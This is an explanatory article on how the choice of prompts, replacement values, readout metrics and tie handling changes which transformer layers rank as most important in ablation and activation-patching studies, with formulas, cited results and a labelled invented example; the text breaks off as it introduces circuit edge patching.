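# How prompts, metrics and ties affect layer-ablation results in transformers

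## What does ablating a layer measure?

Layer ablation tests which layers of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, matter for a given behaviour. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 model and 80 in Llama-3.1-70B. The researcher disables one layer at a time, runs the model on a set of prompts and records how much the output changes. Sorting the layers by the size of the change gives a layer ranking. Interpretability researchers use these rankings to decide where in a network to look for a mechanism, and engineers use them to decide which layers they can delete to make a model smaller.

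A ranking of this kind depends on both the model and the researcher's choices: which prompts to run, which number to compute from the output, which tokens to score, what to put in place of the missing layer, and how to handle ties. Two teams can therefore ablate the same layers of the same model and get different rankings without either making a mistake. How often this happens has to be measured, and some rankings have held up well. Much of the evidence comes from smaller parts of the network, such as single attention heads, and may not carry over to whole layers.

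### What a layer adds

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model starts with a vector of numbers for each token in the prompt, called the embedding, and each layer in turn adds another vector to it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. A layer here means one whole transformer block, which has an attention part that moves information between token positions and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each position separately.

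Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$, counting from 0. Leaving out the normalisation steps, Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, gives the block as two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Both can go into a single term $f_\ell$, which is everything the layer adds:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

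After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. A common metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a specific incorrect token.

For a model with $L$ layers, the final stream is the embedding plus every layer's addition:

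$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Removing layer $k$ removes one term of the sum and also changes the terms after it, because the later layers now receive a different input. The ablation effect is therefore the loss of the layer's own contribution plus the resulting changes in the later layers' contributions.

Other parts of the model sometimes compensate for an ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup attention heads, which do little in the intact model but become active when a researcher ablates the head that normally performs the task. In one set of experiments they cite, the backup restored about 70 percent of the lost boost to the logits. This evidence concerns parts of layers, but the same caution applies to whole layers. A small ablation effect does not rule out a substantial contribution by the layer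 in the intact model.

### Ways of taking a layer out

Ablation replaces a layer's output with another value during a run. Let $F_\ell(x)$ be what layer $\ell$ adds to the stream when the model runs on prompt $x$, let $\mathcal{D}$ be a distribution of prompts, and let $M(x;\, F_\ell \leftarrow r)$ be the model's output on $x$ when $r$ replaces $F_\ell(x)$. The usual methods differ only in $r$. The formulas below adapt the ones for any model component in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024).

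| Method | Replacement value $r$ | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | None |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}}[F_\ell(x')]$ | The layer's average output over reference prompts |
| Resample ablation | $F_\ell(x')$, with $x' \sim \mathcal{D}$ drawn independently of $x$ | A random other prompt |
| Activation patching | $F_\ell(\tilde{x})$ | A contrasting prompt $\tilde{x}$ chosen to match $x$ |

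Zero-ablating a whole layer sets $f_\ell$ to zero, so $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell$ and the residual stream continues as if the layer did not exist. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, do this by setting every weight and bias in the layer's attention and MLP parts to zero. Other researchers skip the layer in code. Zeroing the residual stream itself would remove far more, since it would also erase the embedding and the additions of all earlier layers.

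Papers don't all use the names in the table in the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" for one direction of activation patching, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for replacing an output with the one from the prompt's own paired counterfactual. A reader comparing two papers therefore has to check where each replacement came from.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* objects to zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value rather than a neutral one. Every component takes its input from the shared stream, so zeroing one component's output can give later components inputs unlike any they received in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero ablation the more "aggressive" choice because removing an irrelevant component this way might still disrupt a relevant one later in the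 model. Substituting the component's average output is less likely to do that.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways ablation can hurt performance. In *deletion*, the model loses information about the prompt that the component had supplied. In *spoofing*, the replacement value inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or ends up in a state that makes no sense. Most people who rank layers want to measure deletion, but their results combine both effects in proportions that depend on the replacement value, and the choice of value can change the order of components.

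Activation patching addresses part of this by making the replacement as similar as possible to the original. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example from factual recall. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal outputs, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one output with the saved one, and measures how the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" change. The two prompts have the same grammar and topic, so only the landmark differs. A contrasting prompt in Italian about the same landmark would instead show where the model handles language.

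Patching in a value from a second prompt measures only the effect of the difference between the two prompts. A layer that does essential work for both, such as detecting that the sentence is about a location, will show almost no effect. Li and Janson also point out that the patched value may still carry information that helps the model answer, because it comes from a prompt built to resemble the original. Zero, mean and resample ablation, by contrast, use a value that is independent of the original prompt.

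### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching can run in two directions, and they answer different questions. Call the prompt that produces the behaviour *clean* and the contrasting one *corrupted*.

In the first direction, the researcher runs the clean prompt and inserts the layer's output from the corrupted one:

$$M(x_{\text{clean}};\; F_\ell \leftarrow F_\ell(x_{\text{corrupted}}))$$

If the behaviour breaks, the layer's normal output was necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. The reverse, denoising, starts from the corrupted prompt and inserts the clean output:

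$$M(x_{\text{corrupted}};\; F_\ell \leftarrow F_\ell(x_{\text{clean}}))$$

If the behaviour comes back, that one output was sufficient to restore it.

Noising and denoising can identify different components, as a toy case from the same paper shows. Suppose a later component C produces the right answer only when it receives signals from both A and B. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising only one achieves nothing, because the other is still corrupted. Now suppose a signal from either A or B is enough. Denoising either one restores the answer, while noising only one does no damage, because the other still supplies the signal. The backup heads described earlier behave like this second case.

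Denoising can also hide the work of earlier layers. When the model runs on the clean prompt, a late layer receives the clean output of every layer before it. Inserting that late layer's output into the corrupted run can therefore restore the behaviour by itself, even though the earlier layers did essential work.

Zero, mean and resample ablation are all forms of noising, because they start from a normal run and measure the damage done by changing it. Ranking layers by that damage shows how badly the model does without each one when all the others remain. A denoising ranking would measure something different, and there is no reason to expect the two orders to match.

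### Three test tasks

Studies of ablation keep returning to a few simple tasks in which it is easy to say what the right next token is.

The most common task is *indirect object identification*, or IOI. Li and Janson give the example "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model, correctly predicts "John". The obvious wrong answer is "Mary", so the logit difference is the logit of "John" minus that of "Mary". Researchers make thousands of such prompts from one template by changing the names, the place and the object.

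In *subject-verb agreement* tasks, the prompt stops just before a verb, often with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet". The correct continuation is "are" and the incorrect one is "is". The model has to match the verb to the plural "keys" rather than the nearer singular "cabinet".

In the *Greater-than* task, the prompt is a sentence such as "The siege lasted from the year 1641 to the year 16", and any two-digit ending above 41 is valid. Because many tokens are correct, a researcher who wants a single number must decide how to combine the probabilities, for instance by adding those of the valid endings and subtracting those of the invalid ones.

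### From effects to a ranking

The path from an experiment to a sentence like "layer 9 is the most important layer for this task" has the same steps in most studies:

1. Choose the prompts, the replacement value and the readout metric, which is the number computed from the model's output.
2. For each layer and each prompt, compute the metric with the layer intact and with it ablated, and take the difference.
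3. Average the differences over the prompts, one average per layer.
4. Sort the layers by their averages.
5. Name the layer at the top, or keep the top few.

In symbols, let $m$ be the readout metric, with higher values meaning better performance. The effect of ablating layer $\ell$ on prompt $x$ is

$$e_\ell(x) = m\big(M(x)\big) - m\big(M(x;\, F_\ell \leftarrow r)\big)$$

A positive effect means that the ablation did harm. If the metric is a loss, where lower is better, the two terms change places. The quantity the claim is about is the average over the whole population of prompts $\mathcal{D}$ that the researcher has in mind, for example every IOI sentence the template could produce:

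$$\mu_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[e_\ell(x)\big]$$

Nobody can run all of them. What the researcher has is a sample $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the estimate

$$\hat{\mu}_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_\ell(x_i)$$

The published ranking orders layers by $\hat{\mu}_\ell$, but the claim in the paper's abstract is usually about $\mu_\ell$, and often about "the task" more broadly than any particular $\mathcal{D}$.

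*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) follows these steps closely. The researchers patched hidden states between prompts with an identity cue and neutral prompts, averaged the effect over samples and ranked the layers by that average, highest first. They used the top ten layers for one analysis and the top two for another. Before averaging, they dropped the 40 percent of samples on which the two conditions differed least, by one measure, on the grounds that patching is uninformative when the two runs are nearly identical. That reason is sensible, and they argue that the filter removes noise without biasing the ranking. But the averages now describe only prompts on which the cue made a visible difference, so a layer that matters mainly on the other prompts would rank lower.

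### The usual shape over depth

The average effect of ablating a layer tends to follow a familiar curve when plotted against the layer's position. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave an influential early version in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They zero-ablated each layer in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and measured how far the output distribution moved from the original. Removing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and the final layers were also sensitive. The models were robust to interventions on the layers in between. Across these interventions, which also included swapping neighbouring layers, they kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct token gets the highest score.

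Two years later, newer models showed much the same pattern across layers. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) bypassed each layer of ten Qwen3 and Llama models and recorded the increase in loss over ten tasks. They describe a sharp spike at layer 0 and mostly small values in the interior layers. They also computed layer 0's share of the total effect summed over all layers. For scale, the last column below divides the remainder evenly among the other layers.

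| Model | Layers | Share of layer 0 | Average share of each other layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 94% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 60% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 32% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 54% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 61% | 0.5% |

Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer stands out because it works more as an extension of the embedding than as a normal layer, converting raw token vectors into the form that the rest of the network needs. Without it, every later layer receives unfamiliar input. Abbes and colleagues add that an early layer's contribution passes through all the layers after it, so removing that layer has more chances to do damage. They describe this as a tendency, since later layers can shrink or cancel a disturbance as well as amplify it. On either account, we learn little about the task under study from layer 0 ranking first.

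The middle of the curve is not flat for every model and task. When Nepal and colleagues zero-ablated whole layers of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 60 to 80 percent at certain layers, mainly layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were only 10 to 30 percent and no layer stood out. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports a different shape, in which the first few layers are crucial and later layers matter more the deeper they are.

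A peak far above the surrounding layers has a fairly reliable rank, but ranks are less reliable where many layers have similar values. Sorting keeps the order of the averages and discards the distances between them, so a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 100 both become one place in the ranking. The estimated order of two layers $i$ and $j$ is wrong whenever the error in $\hat{\mu}_i - \hat{\mu}_j$ has the opposite sign to the true gap $\mu_i - \mu_j$ and is larger in magnitude. When the true gap is tiny, almost any error of the opposite sign is large enough to reverse the order.

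Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, published a full table for SmolLM2-135M, a 30-layer model, which makes the point with real numbers. It is an unusual ablation: he replaced each layer's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights, and measured the rise in perplexity (a transformed loss, where higher is worse) on just ten sentences. The first and last layers show exactly 0.0, probably because each lacks a neighbour on one side, so the familiar spike at layer 0 is missing. Still, the crowding is plain. Here are the seven layers with rises between 19 and 25 percent:

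| Layer | 26 | 7 | 16 | 4 | 25 | 21 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in perplexity (%) | 19.4 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 22.7 | 23.2 | 23.5 | 24.4 |

Layers 7 and 16 are tied at the published precision. Layers 25 and 21 differ by 0.3 percentage points, or about 0.07 in perplexity, against a baseline of 22.60. If a different set of ten sentences changed layer 7's perplexity increase from 20.3 to 24.5 percent and left the other layers unchanged, layer 7 would rank above layers 4, 25, 21 and 13. Layer 11 ranks first in the full table, with an increase of more than 63,000 percent, and would still rank first if that increase were five sixths smaller.

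### A small invented example

Real models have too many layers and prompts to check by hand, so this example uses an imaginary model with three layers, A, B and C, and a task with four prompts. Each prompt has one correct answer token and one wrong one. The table gives the logit difference, correct minus wrong, for the intact model and for the model with each layer ablated in turn.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
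|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Layer A ablated | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Layer B ablated | 5.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Layer C ablated | 5 | 3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

A positive number means that the model ranks the correct token above the wrong one, and a negative number means the reverse. The intact model gets all four prompts right, the first two by a wide margin and the last two narrowly. The effect of an ablation on one prompt is the intact value minus the ablated value, so for layer A on prompt 1 it is 6 − 2 = 4.

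## Does the readout metric change which layer ranks first?

The readout metric can change which layer ranks first, even when the model, prompts and ablations stay the same. In the invented example, layer A has the largest average drop in logit difference, at 1.825, compared with 0.95 for C and 0.875 for B. If the researcher converts the same logits to probabilities before averaging, B ranks first and A ranks last.

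### Six numbers from one output

Write $z_t$ for the logit of token $t$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Let $c$ be the correct token, $w$ the chosen wrong token, $p$ the intact model's probabilities and $p'$ the probabilities after ablation. The common metrics are:

| Metric | Formula for one prompt |
|---|---|
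| Logit difference | $z_c - z_w$ |
| Log probability | $\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$ |
| Probability | $p_c$ |
| Top-1 accuracy | 1 if $z_c$ is the highest logit, otherwise 0 |
| KL divergence | $\sum_t p_t \log (p_t / p'_t)$ |
| Loss | $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the token that actually comes next |

Logit difference measures only the gap between the logits of two chosen tokens. It stays the same if an ablation lowers both logits by 3, or raises a third token's logit above both. The difference between the two tokens' log probabilities is the same number, because the sum in the softmax cancels.

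Log probability depends on every token's logit, since the correct token's probability falls whenever another token's logit rises. It flattens out once the model is confident in the correct token. At a probability of 0.99, no rise in the correct logit can add more than about 0.01 to the log probability. Probability flattens out near both 0 and 1. Top-1 accuracy changes only when the correct token gains or loses first place, so an ablation can remove most of the correct token's lead without changing accuracy.

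KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the whole distribution has moved, whichever token is correct. For small logit changes $\delta_t$, Weilun Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives an approximation that shows what drives it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_t p_t \big(\delta_t - \bar{\delta}\big)^2, \qquad \bar{\delta} = \sum_t p_t\, \delta_t$$

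Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the KL divergence, and tokens with very little probability contribute almost nothing to it. After "She poured the milk into the", for instance, most of the divergence would come from changes in the logit gap between "cup" and "glass". KL divergence is also never negative, so a layer gets a positive score whether removing it improves the answers or ruins them.

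If the researcher scores only the answer token, loss is that token's log probability with the sign reversed. Many studies instead average the loss over every token of ordinary text, which measures general prediction rather than performance on one task. The choice of scored tokens can itself create patterns in the results, which a later section covers.

### Why the invented ranking reverses

To turn the example's logit differences into probabilities, suppose that the correct and wrong tokens share all the probability between them. With $d$ for the logit difference, the softmax becomes

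$$p_c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

On prompt 1, ablating layer A lowers $d$ from 6 to 2 and $p_c$ from 0.998 to 0.881. Repeating this for every layer and prompt, and averaging, gives these effects:

| Ablated layer | Drop in logit difference | Drop in probability | Rise in loss | KL divergence | Drop in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1.825** | 0.108 | 0.129 | 0.090 | 0 |
| B | 0.875 | **0.153** | **0.294** | **0.096** | **0.5** |
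| C | 0.95 | 0.115 | 0.197 | 0.055 | **0.5** |

The reversal comes from the slope of the softmax, which says how much probability a small change in $d$ buys:

$$\frac{dp_c}{dd} = p_c\,(1 - p_c)$$

The slope of probability against logit difference is 0.25 when the two tokens have equal logits. It falls to 0.20 at a difference of 1, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0025 at 6. A small shift in logit difference near 0 changes the probability about a hundred times as much as the same shift near 6.

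Layer A does nearly all its damage on prompts 1 and 2, where the intact model has a large logit margin. Removing it on prompt 1 lowers the margin by 4 logits but the probability by only 0.117. Layer B does most of its damage where the margin is small. Removing it on prompt 3 lowers the margin by just 1.5 logits, but the probability falls by 0.354 and the answer flips. Top-1 accuracy registers only flipped answers. Removing A flips none of the four, while removing either B or C flips prompts 3 and 4, so B and C tie and ranking them requires a separate rule.

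KL divergence ranks the layers in yet another order (B, A, C). For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the logit change, so a few large shifts count for more than several moderate ones. Layer A's shifts of 4 and 3 logits are large enough to rank it above C, whose shifts are all between 0.6 and 1.2.

All these rankings are correct because "most important layer" can mean different things. Layer A contributes most to the model's margin, and layer B matters most for whether the model gets the close prompts right.

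### The first systematic comparison

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, made the first systematic study of how such choices affect patching results. They compared probability with logit difference throughout, and added KL divergence when looking for attention heads. The tasks were:

- factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with checks in GPT-2 large and GPT-J
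- IOI and Greater-than in GPT-2 small
- arithmetic in GPT-J
- completing the documentation of a Python function in a four-layer model without MLPs

The experiments used denoising, so a high score means that a component helped restore the right answer. None of them ablated whole layers. The factual recall experiments restored the MLP outputs of several adjacent layers at once, usually five, and most of the others patched single heads.

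The study corrupted prompts by either swapping a key word for a similar one or adding random noise to its embedding. To find which words mattered for factual recall, it added up the effects over all layers at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower", and divided by the total for the subject's middle tokens. With swapped words, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so which position mattered more depended on the metric.

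The choice of metric affected the depth profile less than the way prompts were corrupted. Under noise, the MLP effects had a clear peak around layer 16. Under word swaps, the peak was much weaker on both metrics. Anyone comparing two published depth profiles should therefore check how each team corrupted its prompts before attributing a difference to the metric.

An attention head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows the heads detected with word swaps. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, and a minus sign marks a head whose output made performance worse.

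| Task | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, swapping the repeated name | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, −10.7, −11.10 | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, −10.7 | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, −10.7, −11.10 |
| IOI, swapping the first two names | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, −10.7, −11.10 | 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Greater-than | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, −10.7 |
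| Python documentation, last position | 2.3, 3.0, 3.5, 3.6 | 3.0, 3.6 | 2.3, 3.0, 3.6 |

In every row of the table, the heads found with probability are a subset of those found with logit difference. This did not hold when the prompts were corrupted with noise. The table also shows that results from the different metrics overlap considerably. On the Python task, heads 3.0 and 3.6, which usually had the largest effects, appear under all three metrics, and the differences were among weaker heads. A cut-off exaggerates such differences because a head just below it is left off the list entirely.

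Probability missed harmful head 11.10 because the right name's probability was already close to zero. In the corrupted run, the model gave that name an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The cut-off for a harmful head was −0.027, and head 11.10 scored −0.022. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither harmful head, while logit difference still detected both.

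Layer ablation starts from the intact model, so the problem occurs near a probability of 1 rather than near 0. If the model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, removing a layer that was lowering that probability can raise it by at most 0.01.

### Reasons to prefer logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend including at least one continuous metric that is roughly linear in the logits. Their main reason is that the residual stream is a sum. Each token $t$ has an output vector $u_t$, and the model computes its logit by multiplying that vector with the final stream. Leaving out normalisation and constant terms, the logit difference splits into one contribution per layer:

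$$z_c - z_w = (u_c - u_w)\cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} (u_c - u_w)\cdot f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

A component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name adds 1 to the logit difference in an IOI prompt, whatever the rest of the model does. But its effect on probability depends on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

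The formula covers only what each layer writes directly. Later layers also respond to an ablation, so effects measured by logit difference aren't additive, although the metric itself doesn't add a second distortion.

In a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", the rank of the correct answer jumps at about layer 15, where its logit overtakes the last competitors, but does not respond to the other changes. At about layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference makes the probability jump, after which it levels off. Looking only at rank would therefore single out a different layer than looking only at probability.

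Usually many components contribute to an answer, and a discrete metric such as accuracy can attribute the whole effect to whichever one pushes the total over the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer continuous metrics when searching for components. They consider accuracy better suited to confirming a finished hypothesis, where the question is whether the model still gets the answer right.

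They also advise computing several metrics, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run. Agreement between metrics is stronger evidence than any single metric, and they trust logit difference most when metrics disagree. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes later evidence that on IOI, different combinations of corruption method and metric found different parts of the known set of heads and no combination found all of it, which is a reason for caution about relying on one setup.

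Sometimes the choice of metric barely matters. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares KL divergence with a measure of similarity inside the network, in experiments on instruction following. The heads and neurons with the largest effects were nearly the same under both metrics.

### A smaller margin with the same answers

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Yongzhong Xu, 2026) has the clearest examples of logit difference and accuracy diverging. Xu studied three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The tasks were IOI, Greater-than, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city.

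For each task he selected small groups of attention heads by what they attended to, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured both metrics. These are four of the results:

| Model and task | Heads ablated | Change in logit difference | Change in top-1 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, IOI | 5 that attend to the repeated name | −3.00 | +0.6 |
| OLMo, Greater-than | 5 that attend to the start year | −1.98 | −0.6 |
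| OLMoE, Greater-than | 5 that attend to the start year | −2.33 | −4.6 |
| OLMoE, Greater-than | 8 that attend to the previous token | −2.21 | −6.0 |

In the first row, the logit difference, which measures the model's preference for the right name, fell by about three quarters, from 3.95 to 0.95, but accuracy didn't fall. In the second row, the margin fell from about 5 to 3, and accuracy stayed close to its original 99.6 percent. Someone who measured only accuracy would have concluded that both groups of heads were irrelevant.

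This is not a general property of the tasks. In Pythia, ablating the five heads that attend to the start year cut accuracy on Greater-than by 68.6 points. In OLMoE, ablating five heads that attend to the correct name cut accuracy on IOI by 18 points.

The last two rows show a reversal like the one in the invented example. The previous-token heads matter more than the start-year heads by accuracy but less by logit difference. The gaps are small, though. The accuracy gap is seven of the 500 prompts, and a new sample might well erase it.

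Xu concludes that top-1 accuracy is the wrong primary metric for ablation studies and that researchers should report both metrics, ideally with a measure of the whole distribution. Reporting both is sound advice, but whether accuracy is the wrong primary metric depends on the question. Accuracy is enough to show that OLMo can still do Greater-than without those five heads, since it doesn't change and the loss of 1.98 logits shows up in almost none of the outputs. But it misses most of what the heads contribute to the computation, so it is a poor way to identify which heads are involved.

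### What logit difference leaves out

In the same experiments, before any ablation, OLMoE ranked the correct name above the repeated one on 99.6 percent of IOI prompts, but its top-1 accuracy was 58.6 percent. On the other 41 percent, a token outside that pair ranked first, either a punctuation mark or a word that was not a name.

Ablating OLMoE's previous-token heads raised IOI accuracy by 26 points. The model already ranked the right name above the repeated one on 99.6 percent of prompts, so improvement in that ranking could account for at most 0.4 of those points. Nearly all of the gain must have come from prompts where the top token before ablation was not a name. The logit difference between the two names doesn't measure whether another token outranks them both.

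Researchers often ignore other tokens deliberately. Zhang and Nanda give the example of a head that raises the logits of all names. The head helps the model produce a name but not choose the right one, and logit difference removes its effect by subtraction. Removing this effect suits a claim about choosing between two names, but not one about completing the sentence.

The logit difference has a second weakness, which matters more for whole-layer ablations. It can shrink because the correct logit fell or the wrong one rose, but it also shrinks when the model breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this problem for denoising. The wrong answer has the higher logit in the corrupted run, so any patch that damages the model indiscriminately weakens that answer and looks like a recovery.

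In layer ablation, the logit difference can overstate a layer's importance to the task. If removing a layer reduces the output to noise, the logit difference drops towards zero and the layer gets a large score, even if it has little to do with the task. Layer 0 is the obvious candidate for this error. Reporting the two tokens' log probabilities separately helps to expose it, because both tend to be low when the output is noise.

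Using only the correct token's raw logit is even riskier. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Yongzhong Xu (2026) zeroed nine heads in the first four layers of Pythia 1B and scored 2,000 passages of ordinary text. The z-scores compare each change with the changes from ablating five random sets of nine heads.

| Metric | Intact | Ablated | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 5.955 | 6.005 | 1.95 |
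| Top-1 accuracy | 27.9% | 21.1% | −9.9 |
| Logit of the correct token | 12.19 | 9.19 | −52.5 |

Xu recommends the raw logit as the primary indicator, because it gave the most stable results over his five tests. He takes the small change in loss as a sign that later parts of the model compensate. There is a simpler possibility. Loss is the log of the softmax sum minus the correct logit:

$$-\log p_y = \log \sum_u e^{z_u} - z_y$$

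The correct logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by only 0.05, so the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits must have fallen by 2.95. If every logit had dropped by about the same amount, the predictions would not have changed. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this, since raw logits have no fixed zero point. The fall in accuracy shows that the ablation had some real effect, but a z-score of −52.5 is a poor measure of its size.

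### Evidence from whole layers

Only a few comparisons of metrics involve whole layers. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Two of their three methods for scoring the exam used the likelihood that the model assigned to the given answers, and the third had the model write out its answer.

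With likelihood scoring, removing the earliest layers caused most of the damage. When the models had to generate text, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops in performance. An engineer relying on the likelihood results would have thought many of these middle and deep layers were safe to delete.

Switching to a metric that scores written answers changes more than the formula, because a written answer contains many tokens and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Song and colleagues compared two likelihood-based versions of accuracy. The largest drop was 0.3 on one and 0.5 on the other, but both were in the early layers, and the middle and late layers hardly mattered on either.

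*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tests whether KL divergence can stand in for accuracy in hybrid models, which combine attention with other ways of passing information along a text. For each ablation, the study compares the KL divergence on a sample of Wikipedia text with the average drop in accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks. In a Qwen model the correlation was −0.07 (p = 0.74), so KL divergence did not predict the drop in accuracy. The two measures used different text, so either the text or the metric could explain the weak correlation.

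KL divergence is also numerically unreliable for layers with small effects. When two distributions are close, the usual formulas subtract nearly equal numbers and leave mostly rounding error, which can even make the result negative. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the result is noise once the true divergence is around 0.0005 or less in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 0.00000006 or less in 32-bit.

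Yang and colleagues found that numerical errors in computing KL divergence affected layer rankings in a compressed language model and between 19 and 59 percent of the scores for connections in GPT-2 circuits. The usual fix, setting negative values to zero, only hides the errors and turns some small differences into ties. They recommend computing the divergence directly from the logits with a more stable formula.

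### Choosing a metric for the question

Choosing a metric is easier if the researcher first writes down what they mean by "important." The last column gives a second measurement that would reveal the most likely misreading.

| Question about a layer | Main metric | Check alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Does it help the model prefer the right answer to a particular wrong one? | Logit difference | Log probability of each token |
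| Does the model need it to get answers right? | Top-1 accuracy | Logit difference, for damage that stops short of changing an answer |
| How much does it affect the probability of the right answer against all alternatives? | Log probability | Logit difference, where the model is already confident |
| Does removing it change the output in any way? | KL divergence | Loss, to separate harm from improvement |
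| Can an engineer delete it from a general-purpose model? | Loss on ordinary text | Accuracy on written answers |

The main column omits plain probability because log probability measures the same thing and still shows clear differences when the probability is near zero. Plain probability is still the natural choice when people use the probability itself, for example when a program acts only if the model's confidence exceeds 0.9. Ratio metrics, which divide by a baseline score, need extra care because they can become very large when that baseline is close to zero.

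## How much do results vary between prompts and wordings?

Changing the prompts can change which parts of a model look important. Swapping the names in a sentence usually changes the results less than changing the sentence's structure. The most detailed measurements cover connections between attention heads and MLPs, not whole layers, and most rely on an approximation that adds its own variation.

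### Four ways to change the prompts

The IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" has the answer "John". A researcher can vary this prompt in four ways.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| New prompt, same template | When Sarah and Tom went to the park, Sarah gave the book to |
| New wording | After Mary and John went to the store, Mary handed the apple to |
| New template | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the apple to |
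| New contrasting prompt | Same prompt, but patch from a version where "Anna" gives the apple instead of one where "John" does |

The new template reverses the order of the two names, so the answer is the first name in the sentence instead of the second. The distinction between a wording and a template isn't sharp, and it varies between papers.

Changing the contrasting prompt affects only activation patching and its approximations, but the effect can be large. Zhang and Nanda tried two kinds of name swap on the IOI task, scoring heads by logit difference. One kind identified seven heads and the other five, with only three heads in common.

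The studies below measure overlaps like this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. Here the index is 3/9, or 0.33. Two lists of equal length with an index of 0.5 share two thirds of their items.

### Estimating many patches at once

Most of the evidence comes from research on circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a task. The connections, or edges, run from one attention head or MLP to a later one that uses its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so patching each one separately on every prompt is slow.

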